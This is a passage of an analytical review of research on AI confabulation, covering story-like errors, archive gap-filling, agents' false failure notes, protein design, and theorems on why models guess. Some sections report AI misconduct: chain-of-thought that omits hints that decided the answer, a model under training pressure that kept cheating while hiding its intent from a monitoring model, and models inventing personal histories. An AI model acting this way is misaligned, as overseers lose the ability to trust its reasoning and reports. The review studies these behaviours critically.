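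Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like texts were more coherent, but narrativity barely helped predict coherence. They scored the coherence of 65,287 texts with a model trained to recognize conversations that researchers had deliberately made incoherent. The relationship had a pseudo R² of 0.004, where zero means that narrativity doesn't improve the prediction at all.

The calculation also pools fabricated and truthful text instead of comparing them directly. Even if fabricated replies are slightly more story-like, and story-like replies are slightly more coherent, fabricated replies may be no more coherent than truthful ones.

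Even a strong relationship wouldn't show that fabrication is valuable. The reply that names Spielberg as the director of *The Dark Knight* is as coherent as the one that names Nolan, which makes the error harder to notice. When Li and colleagues asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT to judge whether dialogue replies contained hallucinations, it was right 72.4% of the time, while guessing would have been right about half the time. A coherent falsehood may be worse than an obviously confused one for someone who wants to know who directed the film.

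Sui and colleagues don't claim that narrativity causes coherence, and they say experiments with people are needed to find out whether users benefit from story-like confabulations.

### Filling gaps in historical archives

Gap-filling has a clearer purpose in *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It builds on the scholar Saidiya Hartman's work on archives of slavery, which often contain very little about the lives of enslaved people. Hartman's method, "critical fabulation", uses storytelling to explore what might have happened to them, while staying within the surviving evidence and not presenting speculation as fact. The work is slow, and Sui and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could help.

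The researchers used a collection of 20,686 documents related to Black history and thought, some of them hard to find elsewhere. To keep models from simply remembering the answers, they removed documents that overlapped heavily with the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They chose 156 little-known people and had OpenAI's o3 model draw up a timeline of each person's life from the documents. Experts checked 30 timelines and judged 98.3% of the event summaries correct.

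The researchers hid one event in a timeline and asked a model to write the missing sentence, given its date and the rest of the timeline. A program counted the answer as correct if it was similar enough to the real event. Most models scored below 50%. GPT-5-chat had the best result, 59.7%, when it was given a hint about the type of event and a prompt that cast it as a historian and storyteller. On average, models were best at reconstructing jobs and positions (44.8%) and worst at reconstructing what someone thought or believed (24.9%).

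Sui and colleagues report mixed results from prompts that steer models towards hallucination, although they conclude that such prompts reliably improve performance. When models had the hint about event type, a prompt that described confabulation and asked for it raised the scores of nine of the eighteen models and lowered the other nine. Another prompt, which told the model to use a document it had not received, raised fourteen scores, mostly by one to three points. A third, borrowed from HaluEval, asked for a plausible but incorrect answer and lowered every model's score.

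The last result isn't surprising, because the test gives higher scores to answers that resemble what really happened. A high score is evidence of good inference from partial information, since a pure invention would score well only by luck. The project is therefore better evidence for the value of informed guesses than for that of fabrication.

It also matters how the guess is presented to historians. Sui and colleagues want models to offer several possibilities for scholars to assess, which would make each one a hypothesis. But the task's instructions are to write a single sentence with no commentary, and two of the prompts include the instruction to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference". If someone copied such a sentence into an archive's catalogue without labelling it as a guess, readers would take it as fact. Even the best model's sentences failed the similarity test about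 two times in five. The researchers plan to develop ways of tracking where each reconstruction came from, but they haven't yet tested whether the suggestions help historians find or interpret evidence.

### How reasoning changes a model's failures

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Character of Confabulation*, a study from 2026, examines how this affects the way one small model fails. It borrows a distinction that the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman drew in 1987, between "spontaneous" confabulations, which are confident, elaborate and coherent, and "provoked" ones, which are briefer wrong answers to direct questions. The study turns the clinical features into three measurements:

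- how certain the model is about each word as it writes, as a sign of confident delivery
- how much it elaborates on its answer
- how far the confidence it reports differs from its actual confidence, as a sign of poor self-monitoring.

The researchers applied these to 200 trivia answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With reasoning off, the model declined to answer 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. The study classed 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked ones. Every answer was a response to a direct question, so "spontaneous" here describes the style of an answer, not whether anyone asked for it.

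With reasoning on, the model therefore gave about 14 more right answers per hundred questions and about 55 more wrong ones. Its coverage rose from 31% to 100%, and its risk fell slightly, from about 90% to 83%. Someone who can check answers quickly might welcome that trade, but most people asking trivia questions would not. The extra right answers also don't show that confabulation helped. Reasoning may have helped the model find them, and the model could have marked all its answers as guesses and got just as many right.

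Many of these errors would probably not count as confabulations under Kim and colleagues' stricter definition, because the same model mostly declined to answer when reasoning was off. The result comes from one very small model, so it is weak evidence about larger reasoning models.

### Explanations that don't match the computation

A model's account of its own reasoning is the closest match to the explanations that split-brain patients invent. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) reviews research that compares such accounts with what happens inside the model.

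Some of the explanations models give for their answers are accurate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, names the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can follow its internal computation from Dallas to a representation of Texas and then to Austin. If the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, its explanation would match that computation.

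In other experiments, researchers put a hint about the answer into the prompt. The hint can determine the model's answer while the written reasoning presents a tidy derivation that leaves the hint out. One study that Šekrst describes tried six kinds of hints, and models acknowledged using them in well under 20% of cases.

Written reasoning can still be useful. In another study, researchers removed the information in individual reasoning steps from a model and measured how its predictions changed. Some steps affected the answer, while others were decorative, meaning they did nothing to help the model reach it. Decorative steps mislead anyone who reads the reasoning to check for mistakes or bad intentions. A false step could in principle help a model find a right answer, but Šekrst's review doesn't describe such a case.

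Trying to train this kind of fabrication away can backfire, because penalizing explanations that look bad doesn't necessarily reward accurate ones. In research that Šekrst cites, one model monitored another's reasoning for signs of cheating on its tasks. When training put too much pressure on the visible reasoning, the monitored model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning.

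### Invented autobiography

Models also invent personal histories. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, gave a reasoning model messages in which a user described a real-life experience and asked it to respond in kind. On about 40% of turns, the model invented a past, claiming for example to have had pets, a working-class childhood or a recent breakup. Because a model has no such past, Chen could count these claims as fabrications without checking any facts.

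How often a model invents a past depends heavily on the conversation. In Chen's first attempt, the user's messages invited the model to become someone to rely on, but not to share its own experiences, and it invented almost nothing. When the material did invite sharing, the model invented a past on 22% of turns even under a plain assistant prompt, so role-play instructions don't fully explain the behaviour.

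One explanation is that models imitate people. The crowdworkers in the Wikipedia conversations often talked about themselves, and models trained on those conversations did the same. When asked about medical work, a T5 model trained on them wrote that it was a nurse and found the hospital tiring. Such a statement may be true when a person writes it, but a model that copies the pattern is fabricating. Dziri, Milton and colleagues found that imitation can make the problem worse. In their sample, 62% of the human replies contained unsupported material, compared with 81% of the replies from a GPT-2 model trained on such conversations. Today's models learn from much more varied text, so imitation may be only part of the reason.

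Chen reduced the confabulation rate from 39% to 1% without retraining, by instructing the model that it had no personal past. An unrelated rule did not have that effect.

Chen describes the invented stories as a way of deepening rapport, but no human users took part in the study, so it can't show whether people felt better understood when the model claimed to have had a breakup, or found the model colder when it stopped making such claims. The study also couldn't settle whether these stories make users more dependent on a model, because the relevant comparison covered only 19 dialogues and was inconclusive. A model can respond warmly to someone's breakup without claiming to have had one, so a fair test of the benefit would compare invented stories with warm replies that contain none.

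### Honest reasoning and theories of consciousness

Šekrst argues that making models' explanations accurate could remove something of a different kind. Some theories hold that conscious experience depends partly on a story the brain tells about itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the self as a fiction that this storytelling creates, and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga proposed that everyone has an "interpreter" like the one that explains split-brain patients' actions. In such theories, the narrator has only limited access to the rest of the brain's activity.

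Šekrst's argument can be put in four steps.

1. According to narrative theories, conscious self-experience requires a self-narrative produced without full access to the processes it describes.
2. Current models' written reasoning has a similar structure, because it often fails to match the computation behind the answer.
3. Safety researchers want to connect the two, so that the written reasoning reliably reports the computation.
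4. A model with that connection would be measuring its own workings instead of constructing a story about them, and would no longer have the feature that narrative theories look for.

One objection, illustrated by the Dallas example, is that a model can explain its own computation accurately without inspecting it. Šekrst accepts this but replies that safety researchers can't rely on a match that nothing guarantees, since it could disappear when a model has an incentive to hide something.

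Models might also learn to introspect. When researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activations, some models detected and named it, but models also reported concepts that nobody had inserted. Šekrst thinks this unreliable introspection resembles Gazzaniga's interpreter and is of little use for safety. If introspection became reliable enough for safety, the model would have the access to its own processing that, according to narrative theories, the narrator lacks.

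Šekrst proposes that developers record how training changed a model's written reasoning, so that anyone who later tests the model for consciousness knows what they are measuring. Šekrst doesn't want developers to leave models' explanations inaccurate for the sake of possible consciousness, and doesn't claim that language models are conscious, that inaccurate reasoning is evidence of consciousness, or that narrative theories are true. Under theories that say consciousness requires accurate representations of one's own mental states, more accurate reasoning might be evidence of consciousness.

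The conflict may also be less sharp than the four steps suggest. Šekrst points out that no finite system can report everything it does, because the report would also have to describe its own production. Any explanation must therefore select and compress, so a model that stopped inventing reasons would still give only a partial account of itself. If a narrative theory requires no more opacity than that, developers could train away the false explanations without removing the relevant feature.

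## When agents and scientists act on a model's guesses

A made-up explanation could be useful if it keeps work going. Researchers can test this idea on AI agents that write down why they failed at a task and read the note before trying again.

### Notes about the wrong task

In Reflexion, a design from 2023, the model writes a short note after a failed attempt about what went wrong and what to do instead. The program adds the note to the model's input for the next attempt. The model's weights don't change, so it can learn from failure only through these notes. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without notes.

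Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined what happens when the notes are wrong. They used existing logs in which an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks. The tasks come from ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores by typing commands and reading the replies. The agent is given the task description at the start of every attempt, but at the end it learns only whether it succeeded.

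In 50 of the tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote notes. The researchers measured how repetitive the notes were by calculating what share of those after the first nearly matched an earlier one. In 16 tasks the share was at least half, and they called the agent's memory in these tasks "frozen". The agent needed an average of 7.6 trials for the frozen tasks and 1.5 for the others. Part of that difference comes from the measure, because an agent that succeeds after one note has had no chance to repeat itself.

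None of the 121 notes from the 16 frozen tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to find. In the most extreme case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent pursued that other task for 14 trials in a row, although the correct instructions appeared at the start of each one. In some other tasks, the notes had the right destination but the wrong object.

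A note about a tomato fits the everyday sense of confabulation, because the agent had no information about why it had failed but wrote a confident explanation anyway. Dixit and colleagues use a looser test, counting any note that leaves out the right object as confabulated. A note that said only "I should open the drawers before I search the shelves" would count, even if it was good advice.

### What happened without the notes

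To find out whether the notes did harm, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again, allowing ten attempts and wiping the agent's memory before each one. The agent solved two tasks at the first attempt and failed the other 14. Both of the solved tasks involved examining an object under a lamp, and with notes they had taken seven and eight attempts. The researchers conclude that the notes were harmful in those two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for the agent.

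Their own figures make the second conclusion doubtful. They list ten of those 14 tasks as solved by the original agent in two to nine trials. If those figures are right, the agent solved ten tasks with its bad notes that it couldn't solve in ten attempts without notes, which would be evidence in favour of the notes. But they also state that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, which contradicts those figures.

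It also seems unlikely that an agent whose notes were all about the wrong objects could have finished so many tasks. If someone had matched the old notes to the wrong task names, that would explain both the successes and the score of zero out of 121. A fresh run of the ordinary agent on the same model, with the notes scored in the same way, would show whether this happened. Until then, the two lamp tasks are suggestive evidence that a false note can be worse than none, and the 14 failures provide little evidence either way.

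Neither run tests whether confidence helps, because wiping the memory removes the whole note, including any useful advice in it.

### Giving the agent evidence

Dixit and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first required the agent to quote the failed step, give a cause and write a new plan. With this repair, the agent solved the same two tasks as the agent with no memory.

For the second repair, a program searched the record of each failed attempt for commands that had received the reply "Nothing happens" and commands that the agent kept repeating, then listed them in the prompt for the next note. The share of notes that mentioned the right object rose from 0% to 86% (134 of 156), and the average repetition score fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks.

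In the third success, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It spent its first three attempts following a search route from a different room layout. Once the prompt pointed to the command that had failed, the agent looked for another lamp and finished the task.

The jump to 86% is weak evidence that the model understood its mistakes better, because the new prompt restated the task and told the model to name exact objects. A model could mention the mug just by following those instructions. The number of solved tasks is a better measure, and it was only one higher than with no notes.

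A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, remembered the task without the repair. All 142 of its notes named the right object, but it solved only two of the 16 tasks. It also failed in new ways. In one task, it wrote its notes as numbered plans and then typed parts of the plans as commands, which did nothing for nine trials in a row. In another, with the list of failures added to its prompt, it got stuck typing "check shelf 1 for book", which the simulation doesn't accept. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so these results give little idea of how often today's agents write false notes.

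Dixit and colleagues think bare pass-or-fail results encourage confabulation because they leave the model to supply the reason itself. In a simulated online shop that gives such results, they classed the notes as frozen in 82% of the cases they examined. On the programming problems, where a test names the case that failed, the figure was 17%. But shopping and programming differ in many other ways, and the 17% is only four of 23 problems.

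When the researchers put the failed test in the prompt for those four problems, the agent solved two, the same number as before. It failed one that it had previously solved, and solved a new one on its first attempt, before it had written any notes. More specific feedback may therefore produce better notes, but these results give little evidence that better notes led to more solutions.

### Invented descriptions of molecules

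A more direct claim for the value of falsehood comes from drug discovery. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a molecule as a SMILES string, which encodes its atoms and bonds in letters and symbols, and asked for a description in ordinary language. They put the string and the description into a new prompt with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the molecule stops HIV from replicating. By an automatic measure, the descriptions were only 7% to 21% consistent with reference descriptions from MolT5, a model trained to describe molecules.

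The researchers tested seven models on five questions of this kind, and the scores below are averages across the five. A score is the probability, in percent, that the model ranks a random "yes" molecule above a random "no" molecule, so blind guessing would score 50. The last column gives each model's best result among seven sets of invented descriptions.

| Model answering | String only | With facts from PubChem | With best invented descriptions |
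|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 64.1 | 60.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 56.1 | 55.3 |

Yuan and colleagues emphasize that the invented descriptions often beat the string alone. But accurate facts from PubChem, a public chemistry database, beat every set of invented descriptions in six of the seven models, so true facts are the better choice when they are available. This holds even though the comparison slightly favours PubChem, because its text includes the molecule's name, which might prompt a model to use facts about the drug from its training.

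Falcon3-Mamba is the exception, and its score with the string alone was below 50, which means it tended to rank the molecules in the wrong order. Reversing its rankings would have given it an average of 55.9, higher than it reached with any invented description. Reversal would also have raised Llama-3.1 from 41.7 to 58.3, most of the way to its best result with invented text. If extra text only disrupts a tendency to rank molecules in the wrong order, the score will rise towards 50 without the model gaining any information about the molecule.

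There is some evidence that the invented descriptions mostly made the model more inclined to say "no", whatever the molecule was. For Falcon3-Mamba, Yuan and colleagues counted the cases in which an invented description led to a correct answer with more confidence than the string alone, the MolT5 text or the PubChem text did. GPT-3.5's descriptions did this for 92% of the molecules in the HIV test but only 16% of those in a test of whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. These figures are close to the shares of molecules for which the right answer was "no", which were 96% in the HIV test and 16% in the brain test.

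The researchers also sorted 18,872 of these helpful descriptions by type and found that 85% got the molecule's structure wrong, for example by naming the wrong atoms or bonds. They suggest that such errors act as "implicit counterfactuals", imaginary variations that help the model generalize. To support this, they would also need to show that structural errors were less common in the descriptions that didn't help.

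Descriptions with more falsehoods didn't reliably improve scores more. Those by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 were almost equally inconsistent with the reference text, at about 8% each. Yet GPT-4o's raised scores by about four points on average over the string alone, while Llama-3.1's slightly lowered them. Something else about GPT-4o's descriptions, perhaps the true parts, must have helped.

The experiment lacks the comparisons needed to separate the effect of false statements from the effect of extra text. One comparison would add irrelevant text of the same length. Another would correct the errors in each description and leave the rest unchanged. The tests would also need to be larger. One of the five, on toxicity, had only 11 "yes" molecules, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change that test's score by nine points.

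### Protein designs that a laboratory can reject

Biologists have had clearer success with something they call "hallucination". In a method that Anishchenko and colleagues published in 2021, a computer program invents proteins that don't exist in nature. The name goes back to DeepDream, a Google program that produced dreamlike images. The review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes* describes how it works:

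1. The program starts with a random sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.
2. A neural network called trRosetta predicts which parts of the folded protein would interact. For a random sequence, this map is blurred, because the sequence has no stable shape.
3. The program makes a small change to the sequence and checks whether the map becomes sharper.
4. It repeats this many times, searching for a sequence with a well-defined predicted shape.

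The network's prediction could still be wrong, so the researchers made 129 of the proteins in a laboratory. Of these, 62 dissolved and showed the kind of structure the network had predicted. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, later used the method to design more elaborate proteins made of repeated identical parts. Crystal structures of seven designs differed from the computer models by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

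General-purpose language models can now do part of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target, part of an immune system receptor, the model proposed how a designed protein might fit against it. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

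The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, while specialized models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (about 11%) bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19%, though in a separate experiment.

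The models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of medical antibodies still bound.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* that Claude had found binders for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside companies tested 1,320 designs, and 354 bound, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude did this by running many specialized models to design proteins and predict their shapes. It also had about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions on which tools to use and how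 to filter the designs.

Most of these guesses were wrong. Laboratory tests found no binding for 287 of the 322 OpenAI designs and 966 of the 1,320 Anthropic ones. That was acceptable because one good binder can be worth many failures, and a failed design wastes only the money and time spent making and testing it. Even so, Horsman estimates that testing the Claude designs probably cost more than $100,000, on top of 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips. A model that produced many more guesses with a much lower success rate could easily be useless, even with a perfect test.

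Computer checks cost less than lab tests, but they are less reliable at rejecting bad designs. On MotifBench, which scores protein designs by computer, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The benchmark doesn't test whether those designs would work in a test tube.

### Bown's objection to praising error

Results like these might seem to support the remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that hallucinations are good because they are part of what makes the company's models creative. Oliver Bown, who studies creativity and computers, rejects that argument in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, which he wrote about GPT-4. He argues that being creative means searching for something when there is no known recipe for finding it, which requires the ability both to produce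 ideas and to evaluate them.

Generating ideas and judging them can happen at different times. In a brainstorming session, people put off judging ideas so that they don't discard a promising one too early. Bown therefore accepts that suspending disbelief for a while can help. He also thinks a program that can't judge its own ideas can be useful to someone who can. But people can imagine freely without mistaking what they imagine for fact, so he sees no reason to treat factual errors as necessary for creativity.

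One of his examples shows how a false statement can contain a useful association. He asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that began "Development and the". It answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The second half was wrong, but it was the title of another paper on a closely related subject. The answer might have helped a researcher looking for reading suggestions, but a researcher who used it in a bibliography would have cited a paper that doesn't exist.

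Unchecked ideas can also be dangerous. Bown describes a supermarket app that invented recipes from the ingredients in a customer's basket. One of them, "aromatic water mix", was presented as a chilled drink but would have produced chlorine gas. The recipe was original, but nobody had evaluated it before it reached customers.

Bown's argument shows that generating ideas and believing them are separate in people, but it doesn't show that developers can separate them in a language model.

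### Whether the useful guesses were confabulations

Laboratory testing identified each protein design that failed, and nobody went on to treat it as a binder. In ALFWorld, the agent could learn that an attempt had failed, but nothing checked its explanation of why, so it could still rely on the false explanation about the tomato in its next attempt. In the drug-discovery experiment, the researchers could check each final "yes" or "no", but nothing in the process corrected a description that put the wrong atoms in a molecule.

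An outside check is therefore most useful when it tests the guess itself and the result affects what happens next. But it can't supply good guesses. When Dixit and colleagues gave their agent better evidence about its failures, it mostly kept failing, because it also lacked the skill to do the tasks. These cases involve different models and kinds of work, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in results comes from checking.

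The protein designs went to the laboratory as hypotheses, so they weren't confabulations. GPT-6.2 would have confabulated if it had told a scientist that an untested design binds to its target, and for designs like these it would have been wrong about nine times in ten. The same 35 designs would have bound whether the model had made that claim or labelled every design as untested. The notes about tomatoes and the false descriptions of molecules are much closer to confabulation, but the evidence that they helped is weak or missing.

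## What theorems say about guessing, abstaining and variety

Experiments on particular models can't settle whether every useful model has to make things up. Some mathematical results come closer because they cover whole classes of models, though they do so by greatly simplifying language. One group of results shows that a model that closely matches its training text will state some falsehoods, even if all of that text is true. Another shows that a learner that sees only valid examples often can't both avoid mistakes and cover everything valid.

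### Writing and checking

Kalai and colleagues start by noting that a model that writes only valid statements has, in effect, sorted valid statements from errors. If the training data don't contain enough information for that sorting, a model trained to reproduce the full range of its training text will write some errors.

To make this exact, they turn a language model into a checker and test it on a mixture of statements. Half come from the same source as the training text, which they assume is free of errors. The other half are a random selection from all the plausible errors. The checker accepts a statement if the model's probability of writing it is greater than 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. They prove that

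err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the checker misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?")
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors
- δ measures miscalibration, as the gap between the share of the model's output that the checker would accept and the share of the training source that it would accept.

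Suppose the source consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model's training data includes 800 of the birthdays, but only the names of the other 200 people. Birthdays from the training data make up 80% of the model's output, and the remaining 20% gives random dates for the other 200 people.

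The checker accepts statements with a probability above 1/364,000. Each guessed statement has a probability of 1/365,000, so the checker rejects them all, including the 200 that are true. Those 200 make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The ratio |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The statements the checker accepts make up 80% of both the model's output and the source, so δ is zero. By the formula, the error rate is therefore at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9% rather than 20% because one guess in 365 is right by luck.

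The proof covers the two ways a checker can fail. If it accepts a falsehood, the model must give that falsehood a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too low a probability. In a calibrated model, rejected statements still make up the same share of the output as they do of the source, which is 20% in the example. The true statements among them can account for very little of that share, because each has such a low probability, so most of it is falsehoods.

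The bound matters only if real models have a small δ, which they probably do after pretraining. If δ were large, the model could predict the training text better by raising or lowering all its higher probabilities by a common factor, and training would normally find such an easy improvement. This kind of calibration doesn't require much knowledge, though, because a model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

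### Facts that appear only once

In the example, we know that the model has never seen a fifth of the birthdays. Nobody knows the missing share for real training data, but we can estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is also about a fifth.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to language models and proved that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, minus its miscalibration and some small corrections. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to include users' questions and the answer "I don't know". By their rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model (one that has had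 only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The exact version holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, an sr of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, because the correction for sample size grows to nearly 12 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about sr, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for such facts.

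In the proof, the model's errors concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can memorize the once-mentioned birthdays perfectly, and the rule uses them only to estimate how often people with unseen birthdays come up.

The rule also applies only to facts that can't be worked out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should predict "sandwich" after "tuna" because that word is likely. But if a model predicted words the same way to write whole sentences about strangers' lunches, most of them would be false. There is no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because it can learn the rules of arithmetic.

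Kalai and Vempala point out that this does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. The title of a published article usually appears in several places, such as indexes and its author's web page, so few titles should appear only once. Invented references must have some other cause, perhaps that a model has too little capacity to store every title.

Kalai and colleagues' formula also covers some other causes of error, because anything that makes checking hard also makes writing hard. A model that chooses each word from only the previous two can't use the earlier pronoun that determines whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If the two versions are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A better model would avoid that error without learning any new facts. DeepSeek-V3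 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts letters reliably.

### Models that escape the bound

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors if those words count as valid, and the formula allows for this. In the birthday example, this model would reject every true birthday, so 2·err_iiv would be 1. But "I don't know" would make up all of its output and none of the source, so δ would also be 1, and the bound would fall to about zero.

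A more useful model could give the 800 birthdays it knows and say "I don't know" about the other 200 people. It would make no errors either, but its δ would be 0.2, because a fifth of its output would be words that never appear in the source. By this measure it is miscalibrated, because "calibrated" here means only that a model's output resembles the training source in a particular way. If "I don't know" appeared often enough in the source, a model could abstain and still be calibrated.

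Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but its output is a poor imitation of ordinary text.

This gives only limited support to the idea that confabulation is a by-product of something useful, in this case the close prediction of text through which models acquire most of their abilities. The theorem doesn't show that a model would lose those abilities if it later learned to abstain. In the birthday example, abstaining gives up almost no right answers, since the random dates were right only once in 365 times. But that model can distinguish perfectly between birthdays it has seen and those it hasn't. A real model that does this less reliably may also withhold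 right answers, and only experiments can show how many.

Another group of theorems seems to show that no model can escape. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, set out a version that works like this:

1. Number all the models in some class, and number all possible questions.
2. Look at what model 1 answers to question 1, and define the correct answer as something else.
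3. Do the same for model 2 and question 2, and so on.

Every model then gets at least one question wrong. The proof is sound, but it counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one just as an invented answer does. The theorem therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which is a much weaker claim than that every model must state falsehoods.

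### Saying anything new

Another version of the by-product claim is that a model can't say anything new without sometimes being wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove something close to this in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model as "innovating" if it has any chance of producing a statement that wasn't in its training data. A model that hallucinates must be innovating, because the setting assumes that all the training data are true. They also show that, in almost all cases, a model that innovates hallucinates.

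Suppose at most K statements are true and the model hasn't seen |U| of the possible statements. If the model innovates, the probability that it has some chance of stating a falsehood is at least 1 − K/|U|. With at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, this lower bound is 99.9%. A second result implies that, with the same numbers, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the new output is false.

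The reasoning is that a model can either spread its new statements widely or concentrate on a few. If it spreads them, most will be false because truths are rare. If it concentrates on a few, it will probably pick the wrong ones. Making the model less calibrated doesn't help, and in this setting it can avoid false statements only by repeating the training data.

All of this assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, nothing the model has learned helps it tell new truths from new falsehoods, so it can state a new truth only by luck. The assumption is roughly right for what strangers ate for lunch, but it is wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen. It is also wrong for the protein designs in the previous section, because about 11% of GPT-6.2's designs bound to their targets, far more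 than random sequences would have.

The setting also has no standard of truth other than the source of the training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a statement that isn't in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination even if it were true.

Das and Srivastava tested their idea on simple models that predict each word from up to six before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews and counted a new text as a hallucination if it couldn't be a review. Models that wrote new text more often also hallucinated more often, whether the researchers or other language models judged the output. But models this simple often write nonsense whenever they depart from their training text, so the result is weak evidence about modern models. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

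### Why right-or-wrong grading keeps guessing alive

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives points only for right answers, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and abstaining earns 0.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

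Their remedy is to penalize errors and tell the model the penalty. The instructions would include a confidence level t, such as 75%, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 30% chance of being right would then score 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so abstaining would be much better.

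An answer with probability q of being right earns (q − t)/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when q is greater than t. The table compares a weak guess with a fairly confident answer at several values of t.

| Confidence level t | Cost of an error | Average score, 30% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
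| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Stating the level matters because a model can then adapt to it. If the test doesn't state it, a model that abstains more often will do better at some levels and one that guesses more often will do better at others. Kalai and colleagues want developers of well-known tests to adopt such penalties, because they think a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

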